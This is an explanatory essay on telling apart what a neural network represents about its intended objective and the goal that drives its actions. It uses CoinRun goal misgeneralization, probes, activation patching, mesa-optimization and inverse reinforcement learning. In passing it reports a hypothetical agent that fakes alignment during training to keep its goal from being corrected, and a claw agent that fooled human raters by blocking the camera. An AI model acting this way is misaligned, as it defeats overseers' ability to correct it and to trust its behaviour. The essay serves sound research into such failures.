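# Comparing a network's internal representation of the intended objective with the goal that drives its behavior

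## The intended objective, what a network represents of it, and what drives its actions

A trained neural network can hold information about what its designers wanted while its actions serve a different goal. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are millions of numerical settings, until its outputs score well. Whatever then drives its behavior is a by-product of that process, not a goal someone wrote in by hand. To find out what training produced, researchers therefore compare what the network represents internally with what its behavior tracks.

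The standard small example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to play it by reinforcement learning. The network (the "agent") takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. The computer-generated training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters then moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it mostly ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

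Moving the coin is a distribution shift, meaning that the situations at test time differ from those in training. Many failures under such a shift occur because the agent no longer acts competently. Here the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. This failure became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

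The agent's runs were consistent with two goals, reaching the end wall and moving right, which produce the same behavior on ordinary levels. To distinguish them, the experimenters built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there or come back to it, but this one kept going all 114 times it got that far. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and which training uses to improve the part that picks actions. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly affect it, so the two parts of the network had learned different proxies for the coin.

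It is harder to tell whether the agent's network detected the coin, because the run would look the same either way. Perhaps the network does not detect a coin in an unfamiliar place (Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin"), or it detects the coin but the information does not affect its movements.

Some evidence comes from a network's internal activity. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and found a component of this activity that responded to coins. When the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, its estimated chance of finishing the level jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. So the network detected coins, and its critic associated them with success. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective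 Robustness Failures*, an online account of the moved-coin experiments, ran the same published network on levels with displaced coins, and it too ignored them.

This suggests that the network represents the coin but does not pursue it, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the internal analysis on the altered levels, the coin mostly did not raise the critic's value estimate. No component cleanly detected coins anymore, and several responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or colored ground. Jbkjr and Langosco called these results "somewhat inconclusive". Jacob Hilton commented on the post that the coin component might be less active when the coin is in an unusual place, or might be as active as before but affect the value estimate less. He guessed that it was a mixture of the two. The altered levels also came from a slightly different version of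 the game, so they were less familiar to the network than the experimenters may have realized. All of these findings concern the critic, which does not choose the moves.

This comparison needs four terms. The *intended objective* is what the designers want the system to achieve, which here is to get the coin wherever it is. The *training signal* is the reward or loss applied during training. The *represented objective* is whatever the network's internal activity encodes about the intended objective or the training signal. The *driving goal* is the outcome that the network's choice of actions tracks, which here is something like "as far right as possible". Langosco and colleagues make this last term precise by asking whether a goal-directed model explains the agent's path better than a fixed rule does.

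In CoinRun, the reward was correct. It would have rewarded the agent for reaching a coin anywhere, but the training levels always put the coin at the end. In other cases, the reward itself is flawed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that human raters rewarded for grabbing a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it looked like a grasp. That agent scores well on its training signal but fails the intended objective, whereas the CoinRun agent fails both when the coin is moved.

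### Reading activations and changing them

As a network processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to interpret them. Researchers can break the network into parts and work out what each part does, or they can start with a concept and look for parts that correspond to it. Work on represented objectives tends to use the second approach, because researchers usually already have candidate concepts, such as a coin, a wall or rightward motion.

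The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied probes to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. It used 3,000 episodes of play to train linear probes, which can do little more than take weighted sums of the activations. The probes predicted which squares the character would later step onto and which way each box would later leave its square, and they were tested on 1,000 further episodes. Laid out on the board, the predictions form a plan of the moves to come.

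A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it only finds a correlation, and the network may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change something inside the network during a run and see whether the behavior changes. In activation patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reviews, they replace chosen activations and measure how much the output changes. Steering adds a pattern to the activations, and ablation removes one. Hilton and colleagues similarly edited the parameters of their CoinRun network by hand to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, failures from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while failures from enemies barely changed. When they made the buzzsaws truly invisible, the figure was 32.20%, so the edited network still had some other way of detecting them.

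Probing and activation patching can't replace each other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, patching activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

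### Two ways an objective can enter a network

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects among possible networks, so it corresponds to the training signal and not to the intended objective. Some networks, they argue, may themselves search through possible actions or plans and rank them by a criterion of their own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. If the network plans optimally, the relation between the two is

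$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ are the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ is the resulting policy, the rule by which the network picks actions. $O_{\text{base}}$ scores only the policy, not $O_{\text{mesa}}$, so a network can score well with any mesa-objective that produces good behavior on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a world where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and nothing else can light it. An agent that values button presses will press the button as often as one that values lamplight.

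A mesa-objective is narrower than a driving goal because it requires internal search, and a network's actions can track an outcome without any such search. Langosco and colleagues state that their agents do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Several kinds of mismatch can survive training. Under *proxy alignment* the network optimizes something that went along with the base objective: a cleaning robot that values dust in its vacuum cleaner does good work until it discovers the soil in a potted plant. Under *approximate alignment* the mesa-objective is the base objective plus some error, which arises because the network has to represent the objective within itself and may not be able to do so exactly. Drop the assumption of internal search and these become proxy pursuit and imprecise encoding. (They also describe a robot that wants as little stuff in existence as possible and cleans only because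 it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. Correct the belief and the good behavior ends.)

It is not always clear whether an agent is pursuing a proxy or a blurred copy of the intended objective. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given color and shape, some of them on two different targets in sequence, and then offered them pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly coherent, since one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than color did, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. In contrast, a maze agent trained by Langosco and colleagues to reach a yellow line favored color, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. If an agent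 trained on red crosses goes for a blue cross, it may be pursuing crosses of any color, which would be a proxy, or it may have a blurred copy of "red cross" in which the color is imprecise, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish two ways a network can take in the base objective. Training can build it into the mesa-objective, which they call internalization, or the network can represent it in its model of the world, as one fact among others about its situation.

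A network can represent the intended objective without pursuing it only if the objective is a fact in its world model rather than an internalized goal. An internalized objective is the standard by which the network ranks its options, so a network that plans badly or mistimes a jump is still pursuing the objective, though it fails. A fact in a world model doesn't rank options unless something connects it to the choice of action. That connection can be missing because another goal ranks the options (motivational divergence), or because the fact never reaches the point where the choice happens, even with no rival goal involved (a knowing-doing gap).

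Hubinger and colleagues worry about a network whose goal rivals the base objective, and they illustrate this with an agent on a small grid. The agent values reaching corner B, while the base objective is to reach corner A. It will play five rounds, and if it goes to B in either of the first two, training will change its objective to A. Going to B immediately gets it there once, while going to A twice and then to B gets it there three times. An agent that knows all this has an accurate model of the base objective, uses it to score perfectly in training, and stops pursuing that objective afterwards. During the first two rounds, neither its behavior nor a probe for "the reward is at A" would distinguish it from an aligned agent.

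A network's objective can "point to" the modeled information, in which case the network pursues what it models. Hubinger and colleagues note that information training puts into the parameters might not become part of the objective, and could serve only as an expectation about which tasks are likely to come up. The simple argument above holds for a network with a single objective, but Ngo and colleagues allow for policies with several goals at once. In such a policy, an internalized objective might lose out to a stronger one.

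Ngo and colleagues argue that even a very capable network that understands what its developers want won't necessarily adopt that as its goal, because the training algorithm selects the network's goals, rather than the network itself. The algorithm favors low loss and other properties such as simplicity, and a network that understands the developers' wishes could still have many different goals that meet these criteria.

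### What each hypothesis predicts

For a CoinRun agent facing a displaced coin, the candidate explanations come out roughly as follows.

| Hypothesis | What a probe should find | What an intervention should do | Behavior once the coin and the right-hand end come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The coin's position, accurately, in new places too | Shifting the represented coin redirects the agent; altering the represented end of the level does not | Goes to the coin |
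| Proxy pursuit | The proxy (the right-hand end); possibly the coin as well | Altering the represented proxy redirects the agent; shifting the represented coin does not | Runs competently to the end, wherever the coin is |
| Imprecise encoding | A target close to "coin" but off in places, for instance one that takes in other round yellow things | Editing the target changes what the agent goes for; sharpening it removes the errors | Mostly right, with errors where the blurred target and the real one disagree |
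| Motivational divergence | The coin, accurately, in the very runs that pass it by, along with a rival goal | Boosting the coin information does little; weakening the rival goal, or changing beliefs about what serves it, changes the run | Competent pursuit of the rival goal |
| Knowing-doing gap | The coin or the better move, accurately, in failed runs, and no rival goal that explains them | Strengthening the effect of that information on the choice of action repairs the run | Errors that serve no consistent outcome |
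| Plain ignorance | Nothing about the coin's new position, even if the probe works on training levels | Supplying the missing information repairs the run, provided the goal was right | Does not respond to where the coin is |

The rows overlap. An agent that heads for the end of the level and never represents the coin fits both proxy pursuit and ignorance. Motivational divergence will often also be proxy pursuit, by a network that does represent the coin.

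The behavior column is informative only if the agent is still competent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks this by also measuring how its agents perform on levels where goal and proxy agree, and how well they achieve the proxy, to make sure that low reward came from pursuing the proxy and not from incapacity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a competent agent may also miss its goal while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings.

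A failed intervention is weak evidence because, as the buzzsaw edit illustrated, the network may have a second route to the same information. Suppose someone boosts the coin component while a CoinRun agent is running past a displaced coin. If the agent turns toward the coin, the problem was in detection or in a weak link to action. If it keeps running, the coin may have no effect on its actions, or the part of the network that chooses actions may not use that component.

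## Criteria for saying that a goal drives a network's behavior

The CoinRun agent that runs past displaced coins seems to have the goal of getting as far right as possible. Three rival criteria could be used to decide whether this goal drives its behavior. The loosest requires only that the behavior fits the goal. A stricter one requires that the behavior would change if other actions served the goal better. The third requires that something inside the network represents the right-hand side as the target and steers the actions toward it. The agent easily meets the first criterion but may fail the other two.

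### Behavior that fits a goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) uses the loosest criterion. A network's behavior in some setting is consistent with a goal if the network performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The network doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire it, and several goals can be consistent with the same behavior.

They provisionally define a network as capable of a task if slight tuning, such as a better prompt or brief training on a little data, gets it to perform well much faster than learning from scratch would. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the network has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

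In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent has to visit colored spheres in the right order in a 3D world full of obstacles. During training, a bot that knew the order accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it competently and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralization, because the stuck agent isn't doing anything coherent.

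In CoinRun with a displaced coin, the agent's behavior is consistent with reaching the end wall and with moving right, but not with getting the coin. Likelihood tests and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, can rank the goals that fit. Whether the agent is capable of getting displaced coins is less certain. It can run, jump and dodge, so a little tuning would probably be enough. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents with randomly placed coins, they did so from the start, so their results don't show how quickly an already trained agent would adapt. An agent that can't yet detect displaced coins also counts as capable if brief tuning would fix that, so the criterion doesn't distinguish an agent that ignores the coin from one that fails to detect it.

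### Behavior that would change with its consequences

Behavior can also fit a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but nobody would say that it is trying to. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task on which the network scores close to the optimum. This helps rule out accidental fits, but someone has to judge which tasks are trivial.

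Kenton and colleagues rule out the rock by defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on its chosen side with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

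$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now change $q$ to 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will switch to choosing left, provided it can learn about the change. It will also switch if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips to the opposite side. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right would do neither.

The proviso about learning generally excludes trained networks. If someone converts a heater into a cooler, its thermostat will go on switching it as before, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Likewise, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because its parameters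 no longer change.

Oddly, this criterion implies that the finished CoinRun network has no goal, however reliably it runs right, because the network doesn't adapt. The training process does adapt when some levels have randomly placed coins, so by the same criterion it is directed at the reward for getting coins.

A narrower version of the criterion is more useful for predicting what the finished network will do. It considers only how the network's actions respond to changes that it can observe or learn about during a run. One test would be to swap the left and right controls. An agent that worked out the swap and kept heading right would be pursuing an outcome, while one that kept pressing the same button would have a habit. The agent with the misleading bot did poorly on a similar test, since it kept following the bot even though it could observe that doing so now reduced its reward. This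 version is easier to apply to language models than to the CoinRun agent, because an experimenter can tell them in the prompt that an action now has a different effect.

Kenton and colleagues also use adaptation to separate what an agent values for its own sake (a terminal goal) from what it values as a means (an instrumental goal). The mouse responds to changes in the ice because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenters make its position irrelevant to getting the cheese and let the mouse find out, it stops responding to the ice, which shows that its position was only an instrumental goal.

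The moved-coin experiment doesn't show that going right was the agent's terminal goal. The agent still went right after the experimenters cut the link between the right-hand end and the coin, but it never had a chance to learn that the link was gone. An agent that ran right as a means to the coin would have done the same if it failed to notice the coin elsewhere. An experimenter could also mistake the intended objective for a terminal goal when the agent pursues it only as a means. The agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagine, for example, goes to corner A only to keep training from changing its goal. Convincing the agent that training is over could expose this.

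The answers also depend on which variables the researcher includes and how detailed the model is. If the model omits the thing an agent values, the method instead labels the causes of that thing as valuable. For example, in a model without the cheese, the mouse appears to value its position. Kenton and colleagues analyze a simple system in which an actor picks actions and a critic rates them. In a detailed model, these are two agents, because the actor aims for actions that the critic rates highly and the critic aims for accurate ratings. A coarser model of the same system contains only one agent. In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned different proxies, so the phrase "the agent's goal" may obscure a difference between them.

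### Two accounts of desire

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about people. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it does explains its behavior well. In the best-known version, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its behavior well. Shah and colleagues cite Dennett as an inspiration for their criterion, and Kenton and colleagues say theirs can be read as an elaboration of his view.

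Lederman and Mahowald point out that very simple creatures can qualify on this account, which raises the question of whether a thermometer does too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, report Dennett's answer that attributing beliefs and desires to a system has to explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. The CoinRun agent would have difficulty meeting this requirement, because "it usually presses right and jumps over things" explains much of its behavior. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism still attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

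Dispositionalists hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This is close to the adaptation criterion, because it implies that an agent's actions should change when its beliefs do.

Representationalists hold that a system must do more than reliably bring something about to count as desiring it. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use, the system must have internal states that have content and causal powers, and that mostly behave the way common sense expects beliefs and desires to behave.

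The accounts sometimes agree, as they do for the simulated characters that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss. A language model runs these characters in a small virtual town, and their memories and goals are stored as English sentences in a file. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited everyone and asked what activities they would like. The goal explains this behavior, the stored sentence causes it, and anyone could redirect the character by editing that sentence. CoinRun is a harder case because nobody wrote down the agent's goal.

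A researcher can look inside a network without accepting representationalism. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts two founders of the interpretationist tradition. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behavior, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about a system. A follower of Lewis can therefore use probes and interventions as further evidence about which interpretation is best.

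### A goal that does its work inside the network

Under the strictest criterion, a goal drives a network's behavior only if the network represents the goal, the representation helps cause the network's choice of action, and changing the representation redirects the behavior.

Finding a representation of a goal in a network isn't enough to show that the goal drives its behavior, because the same content can play different roles. Chalmers points out that a system can represent an earthquake because it believes that one has happened or because it has one as a goal. Similarly, a probe might decode "coin at the upper left" from a network that seeks coins, one that avoids them, or one that ignores them.

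There are more developed standards for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four for language models, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent with one another and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
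- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

They argue that accuracy is not enough because many other properties correlate with truth in a typical dataset. In earlier work, they tested probes that other researchers had trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe for goals can fail in the same way. If the coin is always at the far right, a probe for "where the agent wants to go" can't distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the far right.

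Accuracy is the hardest standard to adapt to goals, because goals aren't true or false. Its counterpart should be that the decoded goal predicts the network's choices, including in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different choices. Requiring the decoded goal to match what the designers intended would be a mistake, since a perfectly clear representation of a proxy would fail. Coherence would mean that the choices fit together, so that an agent that picks crosses over circles and circles over squares also picks crosses over squares. Brown and Young's maze agents came fairly close to this. Uniformity would mean that the same representation guides behavior across levels and tasks.

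The use criterion works differently for a goal than for a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use by asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy walk if you don't want to get wet. A model that represents umbrellas as keeping people dry picks the umbrella. Editing that representation toward "false" should make the model pick the newspaper, which is a worse answer but serves the same end. Editing the goal should leave the model just as competent at serving a different end. If its only goal were now to have a snack, it would pick the apple.

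An edit that changes where an agent goes may have changed its beliefs rather than its goal. If someone edits a network's representation of where the coin is and the agent runs to the new spot, this is good evidence that the agent is after coins, but the edit only changed its belief about the coin's location. Changing the goal would mean making the agent seek something else, such as crates, wherever they are.

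Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs also need to be stable over time. Stability seems more important for goals, at least those that take many steps to reach. An agent that turned toward the coin for one step and then stopped tracking it would hardly count as pursuing it. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a list of criteria for intentions based on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. These include resisting reconsideration and fitting with the agent's other intentions.

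Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can settle such questions without a lot of behavioral evidence. They argue that a probe for belief may be too coarse to distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes. Telling these apart requires watching how the system responds when the evidence or the stakes change. They suspect that the same is true of desires, and that even perfect access to a network's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for settling these questions.

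Herrmann and Levinstein lean toward internal evidence instead, because language models offer little behavior to study but complete access to their internals. The first reason has weakened since 2024, because models now work as agents on long tasks. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. Considering both seems right for goals, since the proposed standard of use already involves editing a network's internals and predicting how it will behave.

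The CoinRun agent's goal is unproven by the internal-role criterion. The published analyses of its internals concern the critic, and no one has shown that editing a representation of the "right-hand end" sends the agent somewhere else. The agent may not have such a representation. Chalmers suggests that attitudes active at a given moment would be in a network's activations, while standing ones would be in its weights, the parameters that connect its units. "Right" is the same direction on every level, so a tendency to go right could be built into the weights without any activation that marks the target. A target that moves is easier to look for, and researchers have redirected a maze-running network by editing the activations that mark such a target.

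### Goals that change with the context

All three criteria become harder to apply if a network's goal depends on its situation. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It favored shields less than an agent that always preferred them would, but more than an agent trained on the long episodes did.

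Shah and colleagues place this agent in the middle of a spectrum between "prefer shields when monsters are present" and "always prefer shields". This fits its behavior, but the behavior could result from one imprecise goal or from two competing goals. The difference matters for distinguishing imprecise encoding from motivational divergence. If the network has a component that registers monsters, it might help to switch it off and see whether the agent stops collecting shields abruptly, does so gradually less, or continues as before.

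The same ambiguity exists in CoinRun. The goal "get the coin if it is at the far right, and otherwise go right" predicts the same behavior as "go right" on every level. It's reasonable to prefer the simpler goal for predicting behavior, but determining whether the coin plays any part in what drives the agent requires internal evidence.

In discussing wellbeing, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some philosophers distinguish being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees. On one account, genuine attraction involves reasoning toward one's basic aims, which would exclude compulsions and rote habits. The CoinRun agent might be a lot like Quinn's man. This resemblance may matter for the agent's welfare, but a driving goal, in the sense used for predicting behavior, requires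 only the disposition.

### The network or the character it plays

A language model can write as a patient tutor in one conversation and a ruthless negotiator in the next. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that if people produced such text, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative responses. Frankish asks whether the same is true of language models and, if so, what they would want.

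Some users have gone much further. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) discusses people who believe their conversations awakened a new being with its own beliefs and projects, called "Aura" in the paper's example. According to Congdon, this took off in early 2025 with an especially sycophantic version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the things people talk to have "quasi-desires", a term that leaves open whether these are desires in any deeper sense. He attributes these quasi-desires to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. On this view, if one such entity, Aura, has projects, they belong to Aura and not to the network.

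Under the consistency criterion, the same network can have one goal as the tutor and another as the negotiator, because the criterion assigns goals relative to a setting and the prompt is part of the setting. The internal-role criterion is less helpful, because a character's goal could meet it in full even though that goal lasts only until the conversation ends. To write the negotiator's lines, the network plausibly represents what the negotiator wants. That representation would help cause the lines, and editing it would change them.

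One way to look for a goal that belongs to the network, rather than to a character it plays, is to test for uniformity, which means that the network's outputs favor the same outcome across many characters through the same internal representation. A network may have no such goal. While a character controls the network's real actions, the character's goal is the one that predicts them.

### Whether there is anything objective to measure

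Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a researcher's formal model fits a system. One of their main arguments is that the same behavior can be described by goals of different specificity. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. One can always add another condition to the description, and it is very hard in general to say which version the animal pursues. And if there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so one can't tell from the behavior whether the mouse wants some.

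Some researchers have two objections to identifying a network's goal by looking inside it. First, different systems, and even different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in completely different ways, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Second, a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse could learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, the coin component in the CoinRun network also responded to a yellow-brown shape in the background, so it is unclear whether to call its content "coin" or "round yellow thing".

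I think the argument about specificity is correct but less damaging than it sounds.

Researchers usually need only to choose between candidate descriptions of a goal that predict different behavior, not to find the one true description, and they can make that choice by experiment. When the end wall became passable, for example, the CoinRun agent went through it every time, regardless of who observed it. The researcher still chooses the candidates, much as the researcher chooses the variables in Kenton and colleagues' method. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful heuristics if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them, but they would prefer that researchers study how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations with several agents.

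Rajcic and Søgaard support the case against looking inside a network for its goal with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task had its own pair of Gaussian distributions (bell-shaped clouds of data points) that a straight boundary could separate. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. When there were enough networks for a meaningful test, both kinds of probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but acknowledge that the probes may have failed because of the kind they used.

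The result shows that raw weights can be a poor place to look, and there is a simple reason why that might be so. Suppose that a linear network has one hidden layer, with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. For any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size,

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1)x.$$

The two sides use different weights but give the same output for every input $x$, so two networks that have learned the same function can have weights that look unrelated. They share the product $W_2 W_1$, but a probe that sees only the separate matrices has to learn to compute it. Separable data also allows many different boundaries, so networks trained on the same task can vary even more. The weights could therefore contain information about the task in a form that these probes couldn't extract. It is also a stretch to call sorting points into two classes a goal, since these networks don't take actions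 to bring anything about.

None of this has to apply to activations. A probe on activations usually reads a single network across many inputs, so each hidden unit stays in the same position, and the network's later layers also have to read the information from the same place. Another network would store the information differently, but that matters only if the probe is expected to work on that network too. The Sokoban probes recovered the agent's planned moves under these conditions.

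But those probes could learn to read the plan because it differed from board to board. If a network pursues the same goal on every input, a probe has no contrasting examples to learn from. Researchers then have to either find situations in which the network's goal changes or compare networks trained to have different goals, and the second option brings back the problem of mismatched internals.

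## Inferring the driving goal from behavior alone

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's actions. Because it uses only the network's behavior, it can at best reveal the driving goal and can't show what the network represents internally.

### Fitting a reward to choices

The observer needs a record of the situations $s$ that the agent faced and the actions $a$ that it took, along with a model of how actions change the situation. The procedure is then:

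1. Propose a reward $R$, such as 1 point for touching the coin.
2. For each situation and action, compute $Q_R(s,a)$. This is the total reward to expect from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$.
3. Turn these values into probabilities with the Boltzmann choice rule, $$p(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q_R(s,a'))}.$$
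4. Multiply the probabilities of all the actions that the agent actually took. The product is the likelihood of the behavior under $R$.
5. Adjust $R$ and $\beta$ to raise the likelihood, or weight each reward's likelihood by how plausible it was beforehand.

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta=0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches optimal behavior. Without this allowance for error, a single mistake would rule out the correct reward.

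### The moved coin in numbers

A simplified version of CoinRun is a row of five squares with a wall at the right-hand end. The agent starts on square 3 and can step left or right. On training levels the coin is on square 5, next to the wall. One candidate reward gives a point for reaching the coin, and the other for reaching square 5. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=10$.

From square 3, going right reaches square 5 in two steps, which is worth 0.9. Stepping left first makes it four steps, worth $0.9^3=0.729$. The probability of stepping right is therefore

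$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+e^{7.29}}=0.847.$$

From square 4 the values are 1 and 0.81, and the probability of stepping right is 0.870. Two steps to the right have a likelihood of $0.847\times0.870=0.737$. The coin and the wall are in the same place, so both rewards give the same likelihood, and more training runs would not distinguish the two rewards.

If the coin is moved to square 1 and the agent again goes right twice, the likelihood under the wall reward is still 0.737. Under the coin reward, the two steps have probabilities of 0.153 and 0.177, so the likelihood is 0.027. This single run favors the wall reward by a factor of 27, so an observer who started out undecided should now be about 96% confident that the wall reward drives the agent.

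This assumes that $\beta$ is the same on both kinds of level. If an unfamiliar level confuses the agent so much that it moves at random, the run has a likelihood of 0.25 under the coin reward, and the factor drops to about 3. Five such runs would bring the factor back up to about 220. But more runs would not help if the agent wants the coin and believes the coin is still on square 5, because the likelihood under the coin reward would then be 0.737 on every run. The Q-values have to reflect the agent's beliefs, which the observer cannot see.

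### Agent or device

The calculation also takes for granted that the agent is pursuing some reward. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, test this by comparing two families of explanations. An "agent" picks actions that serve a goal, with occasional errors. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. Langosco and colleagues use this test to define goal misgeneralization formally. For a path $\tau$ through the environment, they compute

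$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the prior weight of each reward $R$ or device $d$. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the network earns little reward in the new setting but $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. Each side is a weighted average over its whole family, not the score of its best member. This matters because a large enough family of devices contains one that reproduces any path exactly.

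Orseau and colleagues tried the test on an object moving around a grid with four colored balloons. They compared a family of devices, which reacted only to the square ahead and the last move, with a family of agents, which each headed for one balloon. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. When the object ran in circles, the device family scored 18.0 and the agent family 37.5. When it went straight to a balloon, the device family scored 18.2 and the agent family 11.3. The object still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

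Whether the observer judges an object to be an agent or a device depends on which goals the observer allows agents to have. In one run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. When agents were limited to a single goal, the device family won with a score of 64.5 to the agents' 92.1 (lower is better). When agents could switch goals, they won with a score of 30.3.

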